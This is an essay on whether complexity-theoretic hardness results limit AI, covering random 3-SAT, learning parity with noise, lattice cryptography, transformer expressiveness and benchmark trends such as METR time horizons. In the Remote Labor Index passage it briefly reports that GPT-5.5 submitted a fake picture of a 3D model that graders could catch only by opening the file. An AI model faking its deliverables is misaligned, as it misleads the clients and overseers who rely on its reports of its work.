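- **Cryptomania:** Strangers can do that too. Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk in front of Gauss and settle on a problem that only the two of them can answer.

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania the closest to the real world but called the evidence for it "fragile at best".

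NP ⊄ BPP in every world except Algorithmica, so the Ingenia Theorem is true in the other four. But two of those four, Heuristica and Pessiland, have no one-way functions, and machine learning would work extremely well in them. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that without one-way functions, a program can learn how an unknown algorithm behaves from samples of its inputs and outputs, in polynomial time on average, though the learned program may have to be longer than the shortest one that works. In Heuristica, banks on which every fast learner fails would exist, but nobody could find one in a reasonable time. Anyone who argues that fast learners fail on typical data therefore has to assume at least that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption than NP ⊄ BPP.

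Theorists would like to rule out Heuristica by proving that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that this is still open, even for the larger classes in the polynomial hierarchy. Hirahara made the main advance in 2021 by proving that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then a computer can solve even the worst inputs in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. That is still far from polynomial time. For 1,000-bit inputs, ignoring constants, it is about $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{1000}$. Goldberg and colleagues also show that one natural route to a full proof would need methods outside a large family of standard techniques.

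### Where random formulas are hard

3-SAT shows how much the distribution matters. Each clause in a random formula has three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2. The difficulty depends mainly on $\alpha$, the number of clauses per variable.

With few clauses, almost every formula has many solutions and a program soon finds one. With many clauses, almost no formula has any. Each clause rules out one eighth of the settings, so the average number of solutions with $n$ variables is

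$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha n}$$

For large $n$ this falls towards zero once $\alpha$ exceeds $\ln 2 / \ln(8/7) \approx 5.19$. The real threshold is lower, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is more than 200,000 solutions, yet many of these formulas have none.

Physicists used methods developed for disordered magnets to predict a threshold of about 4.267. Vorobyev's *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (October 2026) proved that almost every large formula is unsatisfiable at a ratio of 4.268. The best earlier bound he lists is 4.4898. A month later, Achlioptas and Vorobyev's *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (2026) lowered the bound to 4.26678. They credit Carenini with proving that a fixed threshold exists, while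 *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) attributes the proof to OpenAI.

The hardest formulas lie close to the threshold. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ran a standard solver on random formulas with 75 variables and found that the number of choices it had to make peaked near a ratio of 4.26. Well below that ratio, most early guesses are compatible with some solution. Well above it, a bad guess soon leads to a contradiction. Near the threshold, the solver often has to make many more guesses before a bad one produces a contradiction. Formulas above the threshold are easier only by comparison, since Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above it, solvers of this type still need exponential time as formulas grow.

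### Why solvers cope with industrial formulas

Formulas from industry can be vastly larger. One tool for arranging the components of a chip has solved formulas with up to 4.3 billion clauses. Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL:

1. Guess a value for one variable.
2. Fill in every value that the clauses now force.
3. If this leads to a contradiction, work out which guesses caused it and add a clause that forbids that combination.
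4. Go back to the guess responsible and continue from there.

For example, if a contradiction depends only on $x_1$ being true and $x_7$ being false, the solver adds the clause $\lnot x_1 \lor x_7$ so that it never tries that combination again, whatever values the other million variables have.

CDCL takes exponential time in the worst case, so industrial formulas must have some structure that it exploits. Researchers have proposed several kinds of structure, but each proposal has problems.

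Low treewidth makes Bayesian inference tractable and would guarantee a fast solution here too, but *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) reports that many industrial formulas are easy despite having large treewidth. Small "backdoors" don't seem to explain this either. A backdoor is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, make the rest of the formula easy to solve, so a backdoor of 20 variables would need only about a million tries. But *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) reports that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and that backdoor size is only weakly related to the solver's running time.

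Industrial formulas also tend to have community structure: their variables form clusters with few links between them. This correlates with faster solving, but *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that formulas with good community structure are still NP-hard to solve. For example, adding thousands of small, separate, easy formulas to a hard one produces a formula with very clear clusters that is just as hard. Measuring clusters within clusters predicts running times better, but according to *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026), the corresponding theorems need unrealistic assumptions. After decades of work, nobody has found a property that both fits real formulas and guarantees that they are easy.

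Someone who says that human behaviour is one of the easy cases should ideally say what makes it easy. If researchers cannot do this for chip designs, they are unlikely to do it soon for people. But engineers built working solvers without such an explanation, and they can improve them without one. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes AI agents that repeatedly rewrote five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, with that year's test formulas as their only feedback. The resulting solvers beat the winners of the 2025 competition.

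Selection also affects this record. Engineers learn which ways of stating a problem their solver can handle and stop submitting the others, so the formulas in industrial collections are probably easier than the full range of problems industry wants to solve.

### Language models near the threshold

Random 3-SAT is a useful test for language models because researchers can adjust the difficulty without much changing the question's length or style. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) presented formulas with up to ten variables as menu-planning problems. Each diner had likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose dishes that met at least one of each diner's preferences. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on easy formulas but fell to about 10 percent accuracy near the threshold, even though ten variables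 allow only 1,024 settings. The models also did better on formulas with more solutions, as expected if they were partly guessing.

DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did better near the threshold than the other four models did on easy formulas. Its written reasoning looked like a backtracking search, somewhat like a simple solver's.

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models on larger formulas. At 75 variables, most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the ratio. Such a model scores very well on formulas with few clauses, because nearly all of them are satisfiable, without solving anything. To prevent this, they took unsatisfiable formulas and made each one satisfiable with a small change, such as removing one "not". A model scored only if it classified both versions correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores zero on this test, and tossing a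 coin for each formula scores 25 percent on average.

GPT-5 classified 79 percent of the pairs correctly at 25 variables. At 50 variables it classified 35 percent correctly, and only about 20 percent of its runs finished in time. It still did very well at 50 variables on 2-SAT, the tractable version with two variables per clause, which can be solved by a short method. So its performance dropped on the version where, in theory, a general method must search.

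These models are no longer current. On a different task, checking and writing logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that accuracy fell only gradually with length for Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2, while it collapsed for older models. A better model would presumably still fail on 3-SAT, but at larger formulas.

Nobody can solve a 50-variable formula near the threshold in their head, so an AI that failed on these formulas without tools would be no different from a human in that respect. Someone who needed the answer would run a solver, and a model with access to a computer can do the same.

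### Examples from an efficient source

Someone training a network to solve an NP-hard problem needs examples with correct answers. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove that no fast program can supply a full range of such examples, assuming NP ≠ coNP. The class coNP contains the problems where a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". For 3-SAT, an assignment that satisfies a formula is a short proof that the formula is satisfiable, but if NP ≠ coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof that they are unsatisfiable.

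Suppose a fast program tosses coins to produce formulas together with correct labels. When it labels a formula "unsatisfiable", the coin tosses are a short proof that the label is right, because anyone can rerun the program with the same tosses and confirm that it produces that formula and label. The program can therefore never produce an unsatisfiable formula that has no short proof of unsatisfiability. All its examples come from a sub-problem in which both answers have short proofs, and this sub-problem cannot be NP-hard if NP ≠ coNP.

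Yehuda and colleagues also trained networks to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another, which is an NP-complete problem. They labelled a small set of examples with a slow but reliable theorem prover, then made 99 variants of each by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. The networks reached 94.2 percent accuracy on new examples made in the same way. But they had learned something about how the examples were made, so this accuracy did not carry over to the set of all 537 million pairs of very short queries, and it was lower still on a balanced set of long ones.

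Problems that are "easier" in this sense can still be hard. For example, a program can pick two 1,000-bit primes, multiply them, and generate the question of whether the product has a prime factor ending in 7. The chosen primes give the answer, and listing them is a short proof either way. Yet no published method lets an ordinary computer answer such questions quickly.

If the tractable cognition thesis is right, a brain is also an efficient source of examples, though Yehuda and colleagues do not discuss brains. The problems that people write down with correct answers would then also come from an easier sub-problem. A network trained on timetables that people had worked out might fail on the really difficult ones, because they might never appear in its training data. But people have no answers to those either, so failing on them would not stop the network from reaching human level. Yehuda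 and colleagues make a similar point about vision, where one standard image-matching task is NP-complete, yet networks do very well on the images people care about. They add that their theorem does not cover methods that learn without labelled answers, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

This result does not refute van Rooij and colleagues. The bank in Hirahara's proof is also an efficient source. Each of its examples has a short proof, consisting of the keys and the coin tosses, yet finding a short program that predicts the secrets can still be intractable. Yehuda and colleagues' theorem limits how hard it is to check each answer, but not how hard it is to discover the rule behind the answers.

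### Problems that are hard on purpose

Cryptography is the best evidence that hard cases can be typical. A code that was hard to break for only a few keys would be useless, because users choose their keys at random. If today's codes are secure, then one-way functions exist, and we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

Some learning problems appear to be just as hard on typical inputs, and they can be very simple. Choose a secret selection of positions in a 1,000-bit string. As in the bank example, the answer for any string is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd, and about 1,000 correct answers are enough to find the selection with linear equations. Now suppose that one answer in ten is wrong, at random. The chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is

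$$0.9^{1000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-46}$$

so the same approach almost never works. This problem is known as learning parity with noise. A few thousand examples contain enough information to identify the selection, but theorists have long believed that no polynomial-time method can extract it. In 2000 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a method that takes roughly $2^{n/\log n}$ steps, or about $2^{100}$ in this case if we ignore constants.

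In this problem, a learner can turn any secret selection of bits into a random one by making its own random selection and flipping the answer whenever the bits it selected contain an odd number of 1s. A method that worked for typical secrets would therefore work for all of them, so an optimist cannot simply say that typical learning problems are easy.

Human behaviour differs from noisy parity, however, because partial knowledge usually improves predictions of it. In noisy parity, if a learner's guess at the selection is wrong in even one position, its predictions are right exactly half the time, so it gets no sign that it is close. With language, a learner can improve step by step, for example by learning first which words are common and then some grammar. Similarly, knowing only the rules of chess helps to predict people's moves. Some component of human behaviour could still work like parity,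 but most of what people say and do gives a learner far more to learn from.

Several new codes rely on the difficulty of a related problem called learning with errors. It uses larger whole numbers instead of bits, and every answer is slightly off, whereas in the original problem only a few answers are wrong. Solving it is closely related to finding short distances in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that for some lattice problems, a fast method for random instances would give a fast method for the worst instances of a related problem. Nobody has been able to prove this kind of link for NP as a whole.

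On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published new results on these codes, found by its unreleased Claude models. The most prominent is a quantum-computer attack on "module" lattices, which have extra algebraic structure to make the codes efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, gives the attack's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ when the number of structured components is fixed and $n$ is the size of each, which grows much more slowly than an exponential.

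But the attack is useless at present. The American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use $n = 256$. If the exponent were exactly $\log_2 n$, the attack would take $256^8$, or $2^{64}$, steps, but the formula leaves out constants, and CIRG estimates that the attack would really take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while $n$ stays at 256, so the slow growth in the number of steps as $n$ increases does not apply to them directly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the result does not break lattice-based cryptography, and Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic sees no real-world risk to today's security.

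CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends using a variety of codes, but it still advises everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream codes based on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its results strengthen the case for them. This fits the pattern in satisfiability, where solvers succeed on formulas with structure and struggle on random ones near the threshold. Cryptographers try to remove any structure an attacker could use, whereas nobody designed human behaviour to be hard to learn. If anything, language is shaped to be learnable, since every generation of children has to learn it.

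### Optiland

In his 1995 paper, Impagliazzo imagined what life would be like if P = NP. A computer could learn to recognise grammatical English from enough correct and incorrect examples, without any specialised knowledge of grammar. It could learn other tasks by finding the simplest program that matched a human expert's answers. All mathematics would be computer-assisted, because computers could find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write the proof down.

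Much of this has happened without P = NP. In a 2022 essay, Fortnow argued that the world was heading for what he called Optiland, where people get most of the benefits of P = NP and keep cryptography. But he noted that machine learning struggled to multiply large numbers, and he thought AI was a long way from his "dream task" of filling in the details of the informal proofs in one of his papers and checking them. In November 2026 he wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he had failed to imagine that within five years AI would find the proofs itself. One of his examples is a computer-generated formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

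Optiland is good evidence that many valuable tasks, including some that Impagliazzo thought would need P = NP, are not hard cases. But it lacks the guarantees that P = NP would give, so people can find out which problems are easy only by trying them.

Impagliazzo also gives a reason why early success might not continue. In Heuristica, problems are easy on average only relative to the time it takes to come up with them. Suppose it takes a day to think of a problem and twice as long to solve it, and that the solution suggests the next problem. The second problem has then taken three days to reach, so solving it may take six, and the third has taken nine days to reach and may take 18 to solve. At this rate, the tenth problem takes almost 54 years to reach and over a century to solve. In Algorithmica, the time needed to solve a problem would not depend on how anyone arrived at it. In research,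 each question often arises from the answer to the last, so the questions at the frontier may be much harder than typical ones.

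## Does the record of scaling refute the arguments?

In their 2024 article on the Ingenia Theorem, van Rooij and colleagues predict that the performance of real AI systems "cannot scale up" to situations as complex as the ones people face, and that rigorous tests will expose existing systems as "decoys". Companies have trained far more capable models since then. The success of these models can count against the prediction, though it can't refute a worst-case theorem.

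### What would count as evidence

The definition of AI-by-Learning suggests a fair test, which would draw situations at random from human life, record how often the system does something a person might do in them, and then repeat this with longer and more complicated situations. The prediction would gain support if the share of human-like behaviour fell towards chance as the situations grew, and stayed there however much computing power developers added. It would lose support if the share held steady, or if a moderate amount of extra computing power were enough to handle each increase in complexity.

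The failure rate matters here, not the number of situations in which a system fails. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but this is compatible with near-perfect behaviour. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, a system that fails in one in a billion situations still fails in about $2^{970}$ of them.

They also say that developers are running out of good training data, as one would expect if the task is infeasible. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because Dr. Ingenia fails under the theorem even with as many perfect samples as she likes. A shortage of data would slow developers down even if human behaviour were easy to learn.

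### Paid work and unfamiliar games

Most of the available tests measure human-level performance, not human-likeness, but van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusions to both.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of AI on paid work. It collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the longest took over 100. An AI system gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six.

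*AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by 新智元 in the Chinese technology press, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model's successor had reached 41.3 percent by November. Part of the earlier rise came from how the testers ran the models. In the July round, a second AI agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. Even so, a system that satisfies a strict grader on two projects out of five does much of what a skilled freelancer does. A second freelancer would probably not match the first every time either, so the human level on this scale may be below 100 percent.

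The index leaves out physical work and any project that requires talking to the client, and its projects resemble work that people have often done before. ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to the domain-general intelligence that van Rooij and colleagues have in mind. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as a test of how efficiently an AI agent learns unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. Developers may have trained on similar games after the launch, so the scores could overstate how well the models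 handle new tasks. But one would not expect such a large rise in eight months if performance on unfamiliar tasks could not improve with scale.

### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, comes closest to measuring how performance changes with the size of the task. It measures size by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task on which the model should succeed half the time. The method amounts to fitting a curve like this to the model's results:

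$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes on the task, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ controls how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and $\beta = 1$, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 10-hour tasks and about 9 percent of 400-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler et al., 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year.

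This growth is hard to reconcile with a steep exponential barrier. If the required computing power grew exponentially with the length of the task, each doubling of the horizon would multiply the requirement by the square of the previous factor. Suppose that going from 110 to 220 minutes doubled the requirement. The next three doublings, to about 29 hours, would multiply it by 4, 16 and 256, for a total factor of 32,768 over all four. Developers' computing power grew far less than that in the year and a half or so after o3, although better training methods also contributed to the longer horizons. A gentler exponential would still fit the data, as would a function like $n^{\log_2 n}$.

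The trend is more certain than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), although the confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were long enough.

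A more serious problem is that hours of human work are only a proxy for $n$, the number of bits that describe a situation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. On the Remote Labor Index, according to 新智元, the rule that longer tasks are harder for AI does not hold at all. So METR's trend is good evidence that no hard limit prevents AI from doing longer software tasks at present, but it doesn't show how difficulty grows with the complexity of human situations in general.

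### Where the models still fall short

Software has the advantage that a computer can often check the result. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did improve at designing tests, reaching "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year before.

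Results from ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style projections with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. The projected horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. Naam's estimates from the companies' data are about 12 and 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Part of the difference may come from vague or impossible requests, which a benchmark's designers would remove.

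Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly cite these gaps as examples of systems that look better in tidy tests than in messy work. But each gap can be explained without a complexity barrier. Developers train models by rewarding them for correct results, which works best when a computer can check those results. This is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show. The gaps could therefore persist for years even if human judgment is easy to learn in the complexity-theoretic sense.

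### Why a smooth curve does not reveal its limit

Many developers expect progress to continue because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's average error to its size and the amount of data it learned from. Guerzhoy treats such laws as the hypotheses that sceptics about language models want to refute or moderate. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one:

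$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The error $L$ is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of 1.94. This corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-1.94}$, or about 14 percent, for the right token. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take about 100 times as much computation to train. Its error would be 1.81, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 16 percent.

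In this formula, the error stays above 1.69 however large the model. This floor is an uncertain guide to the limits of AI because it comes from extending the curve beyond every model that anyone has trained, and small changes in the fit can move it a good deal. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to data reconstructed from DeepMind's chart and got a floor of 1.82. The two curves differ by only about 0.04 for a model of Chinchilla's size, but their floors differ by 0.13.

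Even knowing the floor exactly would not tell us whether language contains the hard cases the theorem needs. Suppose one token in a million is a yes-or-no answer like the bank clerk's, which no fast learner can predict without the keys. Guessing these answers adds about 0.69 to the error on each such token, but only 0.0000007 to the average over all tokens. The curve would still look smooth, and the fitted floor would include this extra error.

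A flat curve would not prove that a barrier exists either. When learning noisy parity, a learner's scores can stay at chance until it finds the secret selection of bits.

The choice of score can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. It then gets the whole answer right 35 percent of the time, and this rises to 90 percent if its accuracy per digit rises to 99 percent. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained many reports of abilities "emerging" in large models this way, and van Rooij and colleagues cite them as having debunked such claims. But the explanation covers only the suddenness of the improvement, since the model in the example has still become much better at arithmetic.

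The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more general doubt about benchmark curves. A higher score usually means a better model, but the size of the difference may mean very little, because a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If scores only rank models, neither optimists nor sceptics can use them to show whether progress is speeding up or about to stop. This objection applies less to the Remote Labor Index than to most benchmarks, since each additional percentage point is another 1% of its real projects done to a standard that a client would accept. But the remaining projects may still be much harder than those already completed.

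### Do the systems behave like people?

The theorem concerns human-likeness, which fewer experiments measure. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

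A perfect imitation of a person would win half the time, because the judge could only guess. A score of 73 percent therefore shows that the judges detected a difference but took the wrong one for the human, probably because they had false ideas of how a machine writes. The experiment also provides little evidence about scaling up, because a typical conversation was only about eight messages long. It does show that a system can produce short stretches of conversation that strangers accept as human, a result far above the theorem's "better than chance" standard.

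Marcel Binz and colleagues tested human-likeness more directly in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They described 160 psychology experiments in text, including more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. They then trained a version of Meta's language model Llama on these choices and called the result Centaur. In a gambling experiment, for example, the model reads the instructions and one participant's choices and winnings so far, then predicts the next choice.

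Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choices made by people it had not been trained on. Psychologists' own models, each built for a particular kind of experiment, gave about 57 percent. Llama gave 56 percent before the extra training, so it had already learned much of the pattern from ordinary text. Centaur also did well when the experimenters changed the story around a task or the number of options, and on a kind of logical reasoning problem absent from its training data.

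This is quite close to the test that AI-by-Learning requires, because the experimenters sampled human behaviour and measured predictions on new samples. But the situations are small. In most of the experiments, participants choose among a few options under fixed rules, which is the kind of narrow task that van Rooij and Guest exempt. Centaur therefore refutes only the strongest reading of the 2024 article, that no system matches any coherent part of human behaviour even approximately.

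Critics soon found that Centaur behaved unlike people in some tests. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that the model could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of several experiments with an order to answer "J" every time. A person would have pressed J, but Centaur often went on predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. This suggests that it relied on patterns in earlier choices and made little use of the task instructions.

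These are good reasons not to treat Centaur as an explanation of how people think. Two systems can make the same choices in 160 experiments for different reasons, and can then make different choices in a new one. But the critics chose their tests to bring out differences, so their results don't show how often Centaur goes wrong on a typical task.

### Is every successful test too weak?

Van Rooij and colleagues write that if an AI seems very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". They expect researchers to keep announcing human-like systems and then debunking them until the field accepts that building such systems is intractable.

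Weak tests make AI look better than it is. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, tried using AI graders in place of people, and they overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8's by about 2.5. In one project, 新智元 reports, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model itself. But the human graders are strict in just the way van Rooij and colleagues recommend, and the best score under their grading still rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year.

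The answer is also too permissive, because a sufficiently critical test will expose any imperfect copy. Suppose a machine's messages are so similar to a person's that a judge who sees one message identifies the machine only 51 percent of the time. If the clues in different messages are independent, a judge who takes the majority verdict over about 13,500 messages will be right 99 percent of the time. The same method could distinguish the residents of two neighboring towns, and nobody would call either group decoys.

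The theorem is a much stronger claim than that some difference exists. It concerns the system's average performance across situations, weighted by how often each occurs. A test that uses inputs chosen to defeat the system measures how badly it does on those inputs. The failures it finds would confirm the prediction only if such failures were common enough to bring the average down almost to chance.

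Van Rooij and colleagues could make their prediction testable by naming a strict enough test in advance. For example, they could specify everyday situations of increasing length and a level of human-likeness that they predict no system will maintain as the length grows. Otherwise, they can attribute any success to a weak test and count any failure as confirmation. The record so far does not support the claim that existing systems are "off by light-years", though it leaves open whether they would match people across the full range of human life.

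### How much can a transformer compute?

Some critics base their argument on the design of current models rather than the difficulty of learning. Almost all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers before producing the next one. A model with 100 layers uses all 100 for each token, whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or a hard scheduling problem.

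In one example, there are five cups on a table and a list of $n$ shuffles, each of which rearranges all five, and the task is to give the final order. A person would go through the list one shuffle at a time, but a transformer that has to answer immediately can't take $n$ steps in a row. It can instead work in parallel, halving the list each round by combining neighbouring pairs of shuffles into single ones. This takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, so 1,024 shuffles need ten. Longer lists still need more rounds, but the transformer's number of layers is fixed.

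William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this kind of limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They assume that the number of digits the model uses in its calculations grows very slowly with the length of the input. Any problem such a transformer can solve in a single pass then belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of a fixed depth whose components can take a majority vote over many inputs. Addition, multiplication and sorting are in this class. Theorists believe that the cup problem is not, though nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. If the theorists are right, every such transformer that answers immediately will fail once the list of shuffles is long enough.

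"Long enough" may mean a very long list. The parallel method would need only twenty rounds for a million shuffles, so a large model's depth may be enough for the lengths people care about. Training might not find that method, though, and the model might well learn one that works only on short lists.

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka count operations instead of layers in *Hallucination Stations* (2025). A small Llama model with about 3.2 billion parameters performs roughly 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, whatever the prompt asks for. For longer prompts, the number grows at most with the square of the prompt's length, $n$. But a theorem from the 1960s proves that, for any such limit, some problems take longer to solve. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will unavoidably give wrong answers to tasks that take $n^3$ steps or more, and that AI agents can't reliably check one another's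 work on such tasks.

This is right for large enough inputs, but it leaves out the constants. The small Llama model performs about two operations per parameter for every token, so a prompt of $n$ tokens gets at least $6.4 \times 10^9 \times n$ operations, which is more than $n^3$ until $n$ passes 80,000. The model therefore has enough operations for ordinary prompts, although it may be unable to arrange them in the right order within its layers. Sikka and Sikka say that, among other tasks, an agent can't check whether a route through many cities is the shortest possible, but people have no fast general method for that either.

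### Written steps and tools

The limit on a single pass matters less when a model can write down its work. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can record the order of the cups after every shuffle and use one pass per step. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. If the tractable cognition thesis is right, this includes every function that human minds compute. The result concerns what transformers could compute with the right parameters, so it does not show that training would find those parameters, even if intermediate steps in the training data make learning easier.

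Sikka and Sikka doubt that written reasoning gets around the limit, because models write far fewer steps than hard tasks require. Writing out every step can certainly be expensive. A calculation of $n^2$ steps on a 1,000-token input takes a million steps. At one token per step, it would cost $40 at Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2 output. A calculation of $n^3$ steps would cost $40,000. The model also has to process a growing record of earlier steps, so the total work increases faster than the number of steps.

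Errors add up too. If each step is right 99.99 percent of the time, a calculation of 10,000 steps has a 37 percent chance of containing no mistakes, and one of a million steps has practically no chance. The accuracy of long written calculations therefore depends on whether the model can detect and correct its mistakes.

A model with access to a computer can avoid most of this work by writing a short program and running it. An ordinary processor does a million simple steps in about a millisecond and almost never makes an error. The model then only has to get the program right, and its fixed number of layers no longer limits the length of the calculation. NP-hard problems remain as hard as they are for any other computer. Tools help much less with the tasks on which METR found models weakest, since nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether a philosophical argument is good.

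## Should these arguments change forecasts of AI capability?

A forecaster who doubts that the Ingenia Theorem applies to people could still use hardness results as a rough guide if those results had a good record of predicting what machines would fail to do. People have used them this way for about fifty years. The best-known cases involve search, training neural networks and predicting protein shapes.

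### Lighthill's combinatorial explosion

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. He proved no theorem about this, but inferred that general-purpose programs were unlikely to get beyond toy problems and that programs would do well only in narrow fields where people supplied most of the knowledge. British funding for AI research fell sharply afterwards.

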